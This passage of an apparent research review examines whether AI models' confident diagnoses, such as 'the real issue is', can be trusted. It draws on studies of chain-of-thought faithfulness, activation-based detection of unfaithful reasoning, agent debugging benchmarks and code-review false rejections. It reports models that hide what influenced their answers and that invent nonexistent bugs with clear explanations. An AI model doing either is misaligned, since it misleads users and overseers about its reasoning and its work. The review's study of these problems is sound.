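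Three of the four training changes made the models reveal the table much more often, but none stopped the models from writing it. In a separate test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on math without hints later followed wrong hints about as often as one with standard training, but it was more likely to mention them. All the models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the systems most people use.

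### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from the inside

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) try to detect unfaithful reasoning from a model's activations. They apply the Jacobian lens, a tool Anthropic's researchers built to see what a model is ready to output, at many points in the chain of thought and in many layers. They then train a simple classifier on examples that existing benchmarks labeled faithful or unfaithful.

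Their score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful reasoning, so guessing gives 50%. Across five datasets, the classifier averaged 74.9% for a Qwen3 model and 73.7% for a Llama 3.1 model. The best competing methods averaged 65.5% and 64.4%. A language model that read only the text of Qwen3's reasoning did little better than guessing on most datasets, which agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that the text reveals little about whether the reasoning is faithful.

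If the classifier were 75% accurate on both faithful and unfaithful chains of thought, a warning from it would have a likelihood ratio of 3. If one chain of thought in five is unfaithful, a warning raises the probability of unfaithfulness from 20% to only 43%. Outside users of commercial models can't run the method, because it needs access to the activations. The classifier also learns from other people's labels, including any mistakes in them.

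Activations that the classifier associated with faithful reasoning leaned toward words about the context of the problem, and later toward words about checking. Activations associated with unfaithful reasoning moved away from context words early and leaned toward words about explaining and reporting. That would fit a model that has stopped working on the problem and started presenting a conclusion. This could matter for diagnostic phrases, but these are average differences between labeled groups, and the study didn't test whether any particular phrase indicates unfaithful reasoning.

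### From a whole answer to one sentence

A model's faithfulness rate is the share of real influences on its answers that it acknowledges. If the rate is 70% and the model says "I blame the database because of the log", that doesn't mean there is a 70% chance that the log was the reason. To estimate that chance, a reader would need to know what share of the influences the model acknowledges are real.

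In an invented example, a log changes a model's conclusion in 30 of 100 diagnoses, and the model credits the log in 21 of those 30, a faithfulness rate of 70%. To judge whether one of these statements is true, the reader also needs to know how often the model credits the log in the other 70 diagnoses, where the log made no difference. If the model does so twice, 21 of its 23 statements crediting the log are true, or 91%. If it does so 21 times, only half are true. The faithfulness rate is the same in both cases. Young examined only the cases where a hint had changed the answer, so his rates can't distinguish between these two models. Hase and Potts also counted false alarms, so their results are more useful for judging a single sentence, though only for the kinds of cue they tested.

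Hint experiments also use a different unit of assessment. They give one verdict on a whole chain of thought, which may contain hundreds of sentences, and we can't tell from that verdict which sentences to believe. A single omission can make the whole text count as unfaithful even if every sentence in it is accurate. A text that acknowledges the hint counts as faithful even if it also cites three reasons that had no influence.

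A user can sometimes test whether a model's stated reason affected its answer. If the model names the database as the cause and cites the log as its reason, she can ask again in a new conversation without the log, preferably several times because the answers vary. If the model then usually names a different cause, the log probably mattered. If it still names the database every time, the log wasn't needed for that conclusion, and she can look for what else in her question pointed that way.

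## How often the problem a model names is the right one

A model can report its reasons faithfully and still name the wrong cause. To measure how often models name the right one, researchers need problems with known causes, and software has many of them. Public fixes for thousands of bugs show where each fault was. Researchers can also break a working system on purpose and ask a model what is wrong with it.

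A diagnosis can be right in one respect and fail in another. In the slow-page example, an agent that says "the database" has *located* the fault. It has *explained* the fault if it can say how one query per item adds up to a ten-second wait. It has reached that explanation *through evidence* if it looked at timings or logs that rule out other possible causes. "The real issue is the database" suggests that the agent has done all three, but a test that grades only the final answer usually checks only whether the agent located the fault.

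### Right place, incomplete explanation

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, graded how well AI agents located a fault separately from how well they explained it. They used a test application built from many small programs, or *services*, that call one another. A fault in one service can slow or crash the services that depend on it, so the alarm may go off several services away from the fault. For each of 500 planted failures, the researchers mapped the fault's route from service to service. Nine agent systems investigated every failure using the same Qwen model, and one of them repeated the work with Claude Sonnet 4.6, making 5,000 investigations in total.

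Each agent had to name the faulty service and draw its own map of the route. The researchers scored the links in that map with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × links in both maps ÷ (links in the agent's map + links in the true map)

If the maps have four links each and share two, the score is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. The table shows six of the ten combinations of system and model.

| Agent system (model) | Named the right service | Link score when right | Link score when wrong |
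|---|---|---|---|
| mABC (Qwen) | 42.6% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| OpenRCA (Qwen) | 46.6% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| TaskWeaver (Qwen) | 65.2% | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Claude Code (Qwen) | 79.6% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| ThinkDepth.ai (Qwen) | 79.2% | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| ThinkDepth.ai (Sonnet) | 90.0% | 0.67 | 0.37 |

Even agents that named the right service drew incomplete or partly wrong maps. Switching from Qwen to Sonnet raised accuracy by almost 11 points but barely changed the link score. Sonnet's correct answers probably include harder cases that Qwen missed, so Sonnet may have improved more than the link scores show. The agents also drew their maps at the end, in response to a separate prompt, so some links may be missing because the agents made mistakes when drawing.

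Accuracy also depended on how far the fault was from the alarm. With Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai named the right service in 85.5% of cases when the fault was two links away and 57.1% when it was five links away. There was no such decline with Sonnet, although the percentages imply only about 21 cases at the greatest distance.

The same gap appears when agents have to find the faulty lines of code. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. Agents received the bug report and the code from before the fix, and had to identify the blocks that caused the failure. Half of these blocks were at most four lines long. The most accurate model, GPT-6 Astra, found 86.1% of the faulty files but only 72.6% of the faulty blocks, and fewer than half of the blocks it flagged were at fault. Since the bugs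 are public, models may have seen some of the fixes in training, so these figures may overstate their accuracy on new bugs.

The scoring is strict, but it doesn't seem to reject many good diagnoses. The researchers reviewed 20 diagnoses by GPT-5.4 that had identified none of the faulty blocks, and found that 16 were wrong or incomplete. The other four described the failure correctly but pointed to a different place where an engineer could have intervened.

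### Evidence that agents leave unused

Lu and colleagues also measured how often agents followed up when a query turned up a service on the fault's route. Sonnet followed up at least part of what it had found in 54.3% of its steps, compared with 24.9% for Qwen. Failed investigations were also longer. With Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai averaged 50.7 rounds of queries when it was wrong and 43.1 when it was right.

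Two of the researchers then classified what had gone wrong in ThinkDepth.ai's 154 failures. One investigation could have several flaws.

| Flaw in the investigation | Qwen (104 failures) | Sonnet (50 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed that one service affected another without testing that link | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Never checked the resources of specific services, such as memory | 63.5% | 34.0% |
| Never compared the data with a healthy period | 51.9% | 26.0% |
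| Treated silence or missing data as a sign of health | 44.2% | 30.0% |
| Misread what the data meant, such as which service had called which | 61.5% | 86.0% |
| Blamed the most conspicuous symptom | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 34.6% | 28.0% |

Qwen more often failed to collect the evidence, while Sonnet more often collected it and misread it. A user who asks "did you check the logs?" would catch many of Qwen's mistakes but fewer of Sonnet's.

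These percentages come only from failed investigations, and successful ones can have the same flaws. On a second set of 57 failures, the researchers classified right and wrong answers from six agent systems and found an average of 3.29 flaws in wrong answers and 0.71 in right ones. The difference is large, but reviewers may find it easier to spot a flaw once they know the answer is wrong.

The researchers then added checks aimed at these flaws. They gave the agent an overview of the available data and instructions to audit its own work before it made its first query. They also required it to reconcile its answer with the evidence it had collected before submitting that answer. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent system, model and test set, by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points.

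Both of those extremes come from the set of 57 failures, where 3.5 points is two more correct answers. The system that gained 35.1 points had started with only two correct. The most dependable figure comes from running ThinkDepth.ai with another model, Doubao, five times on each of 400 other incidents. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%. The agent also processed 80% more text, but that alone doesn't explain the gain, because a version with only half of the checks processed even more text and gained just 4.1 points.

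Misreading the data was the exception, because the checks did not appear to reduce it. Across the six systems, it occurred in 11.8% of investigations without the checks and 13.6% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The checks seem better at getting an agent to look at the evidence than at getting it to interpret the evidence correctly.

How well a model explains a bug also depends on the kind of evidence it is given. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, had three models explain 12 bugs using 93 combinations of material, including the code, the failing test, the error message and the documentation. Each explanation received a score from 0 to 6. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was given two items, including the code raised its average score by about 1.2 points, including the test raised it by about 1, and including the documentation lowered it by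 roughly half a point. Good evidence doesn't help every model equally. Even with all the material, GPT-5 mini scored only 1.4, compared with 4.5 for DeepSeek.

Those scores call for some caution because each model graded its own explanations on the criteria that required judgment. The researchers compared the models' grades with those of 12 people and reported agreement of 74% to 88% on the main criteria. But people and models both passed most of the explanations. At those pass rates, two graders who ignored the text would agree about 74% to 87% of the time, so the comparison can't show that the models distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

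Without the code, models can have trouble identifying even the broad category of a bug's cause. *AutoEmpirical* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had five models choose the cause of each of 684 bugs from a fixed list, using only written reports. The best model was right for 49% of the bugs. A user's two-sentence description of a slow page gives a model even less information.

### First hypotheses and second runs

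An agent asked to diagnose the same problem again may give a different answer. Jiang and colleagues ran each agent three times on every bug and called a bug *flaky* for an agent if the share of faulty blocks it found varied by more than 20 percentage points across the runs. For GPT-6 Astra, 12% of the bugs were flaky, compared with 30% for the least stable models.

Small choices early in the search can decide the result. For one bug in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, the model opened the same log file in both successful and failed attempts. In the successful attempts, it searched the file for the word "Exception" and found the decisive error. In the failed ones, it read particular lines or searched for messages about how the servers elect a leader, and found temporary errors instead.

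ThinkDepth.ai investigated each of 400 incidents five times. Without the added checks, the agent was right at least once on 62.3% of the incidents, and its average accuracy was 43.5%. So on incidents it solved at least once, any one run was right about 70% of the time (43.5 ÷ 62.3). With the checks, that figure was 72%. The checks helped the agent solve more incidents but did little to make it more consistent on those it could solve.

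The details in the bug report also strongly affect the diagnosis. When a report had no usable stack trace (the list of functions running at the time of a crash) but named a faulty function, the best configuration found 94.8% of the faulty blocks. When it named neither the function nor its file, the best result was 65.6%. A model's confident diagnosis may therefore depend partly on the skill of the person who wrote the report.

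A report can also mislead an agent. Another ZooKeeper report described problems that arose while servers were forming a group, so agents tended to search only the folder that handles groups. The cause was in the folder above, in code that kept an old database in memory when a server restarted. Jiang and colleagues call this *tunnel vision*, where the agent settles on a plausible explanation and keeps adding detail to it.

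To estimate how often agents move on from a wrong first lead, the study counted runs whose final diagnosis blamed neither of the first two source files the agent had opened. Only 26 of 124 runs (21%) met this test. The measure is rough because an agent that opens the right file first has no reason to move on. Most of the runs came from GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini, which are older than the best models in the study.

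The same counts suggest that moving on isn't a good sign in itself. Of the 26 runs that ended somewhere new, 9 (35%) succeeded, compared with 71 of the other 98 (72%). Hard bugs probably explain much of that difference, as hard problems did when models changed course in math. An agent that writes "wait, the real issue is somewhere else" may be recovering or just struggling.

### Faults that aren't there

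The problems so far all had a cause to find, but code review also includes correct code, where any diagnosis is false. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on a correct and a faulty solution to each of more than 700 short programming tasks. The models judged whether each solution met the written description, without running it. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no.

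The table shows how often the models rejected correct code on MBPP, the largest of the three sets of tasks.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

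Asking for an explanation doubled GPT-4o's false rejections, made little difference to Claude's and Gemini's, and reduced Mistral's. When the prompt also asked for a fix, all five models rejected more correct code than they did with the plain question. The prompts asked for the verdict first, so the written explanation could not have affected it. The request itself must have changed the verdicts, perhaps because mentioning problems and fixes suggests that there is something to fix.

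GPT-4o's verdicts became much less informative when it also had to explain and fix the code. With the plain question, it rejected 96.3% of the faulty solutions and 35.9% of the correct ones, so a faulty solution was 2.7 times as likely to be rejected as a correct one. With the added tasks, it rejected practically all of the faulty solutions and 87.9% of the correct ones, and the ratio fell to about 1.1. Even a detailed explanation of what was wrong with the code was therefore almost no evidence that the code was faulty.

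Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. Nearly half (48.2%) described a nonexistent logic error, often without an input that would make the program fail. Another 14.1% cited an invented requirement, 13.2% described a nonexistent boundary mistake, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the task. These are common kinds of real bugs, which helps explain why such claims sound credible.

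Some of the rejections may have been reasonable because, as the researchers point out, a description can allow several readings while the reference solution follows only one. But ambiguous descriptions alone can't easily explain rates this high, especially since GPT-4o's rate more than doubled on the same tasks. The models are also old by current standards, so today's models may invent fewer faults.

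When the models correctly rejected faulty code, they identified the symptom much more often than the cause. With the longest prompt, their explanations matched the known symptom in 91% to 100% of cases but the known type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. GPT-4o did the matching, and it may have been too strict about causes. For example, one program that counted digits stopped its loop at 12 when it should have stopped at 0. The model pointed to that condition, but GPT-4o counted the explanation as a mismatch because the model called the problem missing logic, while the official label was for a wrong value.

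Running the code removed many of the invented faults. The researchers tested the original program and the model's proposed fix. If the original passed and the fix behaved the same way or did worse, they overruled the model's rejection. Averaged over the five models, false rejections on MBPP fell from 69.0% to 28.9%, while acceptance of faulty code rose only slightly. However, the method relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, and many real projects lack tests that complete.

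### Clear explanations of the wrong cause

If models explained wrong causes badly, readers could use the quality of an explanation to judge whether the cause was right. *KernelDiag* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this. Its system ranks the functions most likely to have caused a crash in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, then explains how the first one led to the crash. It ranked the right function first in 93 of 279 crashes. GPT-5.2, which could see the engineers' fix, scored each explanation from 1 to 5.

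| Average score | Right function (93 crashes) | Wrong function (186 crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the real cause | 3.65 | 2.48 |
| Usefulness for debugging | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Clarity | 4.28 | 4.18 |

The explanations were about equally clear whether they named the right function or the wrong one, and two competing systems showed the same pattern. Without the crash report, the most important piece of evidence, KernelDiag ranked the right function first only 7% of the time, compared with 33% when it had the report. Its explanations' score for agreement with the real cause fell from 2.97 to 1.14, but their clarity score fell only from 4.22 to 3.97.

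People may notice a difference that GPT-5.2 didn't. Three experienced kernel testers gave explanations an average of 4.55 for clarity when the right function came first, and their published averages imply about 3.92 when it came second to tenth. GPT-5.2 gave both groups of explanations 4.28. But the testers may have found an explanation clearer because they agreed with it, and a user who doesn't know the cause can't judge it that way.

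Porbeck and colleagues gave explanations of bugs to a model that tried to repair them. They also found that whether an explanation identified the problem and suggested a concrete step predicted successful repairs better than whether it was readable or brief. Poor explanations could be worse than none. DeepSeek repaired the bug in 50% of attempts without an explanation. When it explained bugs using three kinds of evidence, it succeeded in 89% of attempts with the highest-scoring quarter of its explanations and 34% with the lowest-scoring quarter. Easier bugs may have led to both better explanations and more successful repairs, so the quality of the explanations probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

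Jiang and colleagues reduced that problem by comparing repairs of the same six bugs in a very small trial. The repair agent edited the faulty block in 50% of attempts with an accurate diagnosis, 11% without a diagnosis, and 0% with an inaccurate one.

### Testing the phrase against known causes

None of these six studies compares the accuracy of diagnoses with and without a phrase such as "the root cause is". The closest measure is clarity, but a hedged explanation can be as clear as a confident one. The tests also required a definite answer, so an agent that would have told a user "it could be the database or the server" had to choose one. The accuracy rates therefore include guesses that the agent might not have introduced with "the real issue is".

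The missing measurement is *calibration*, or how well expressed confidence matches accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days when she gives an 80% chance of rain. "The real issue is" doesn't state a probability, but researchers can still count how often the cause a model names this way is right.

The bugs collected by Jiang and colleagues would be a good starting point for a study. Agents would investigate each bug several times and write an ordinary reply to a user, without being told to commit to one cause. Readers who didn't know the real causes would sort the replies into those with a diagnostic phrase, those with a hedge such as "probably", and those with neither. Someone would then remove any wording that might influence the next group of readers, who would compare the named causes with the real ones.

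Researchers would need to compare replies with a diagnostic phrase, plain replies and hedged replies separately, rather than just comparing hedged replies with all the others. Suppose the named cause was right in 70% of replies with a diagnostic phrase, 68% of plain replies and 45% of hedged ones. A hedge would then be a useful warning, but a diagnostic phrase would be barely better evidence that the cause was right than a plain statement. To reliably detect a difference between 60% and 70%, the researchers would need about 350 independent replies of each kind, and more if many of them concerned the same bugs.

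Researchers would also have to compare replies about the same bug, so that differences in difficulty don't distort the result. Some of the tasks should contain no fault, because a test with only real bugs can't show whether a model would write "the root cause is" about working code.

The same design could test what agents say about their own mistakes. A user who asks "what did you do wrong?" assumes there was a mistake, much as the code-review prompt implied that there might be something to fix. Researchers could let an agent finish a task, secretly introduce a fault into half of the results, and ask the agent what went wrong. They could then check the record of its actions to see whether it had made the mistake it reported. If it reported mistakes about as often when its work was sound, "I see my mistake" would not be evidence that it had made one.
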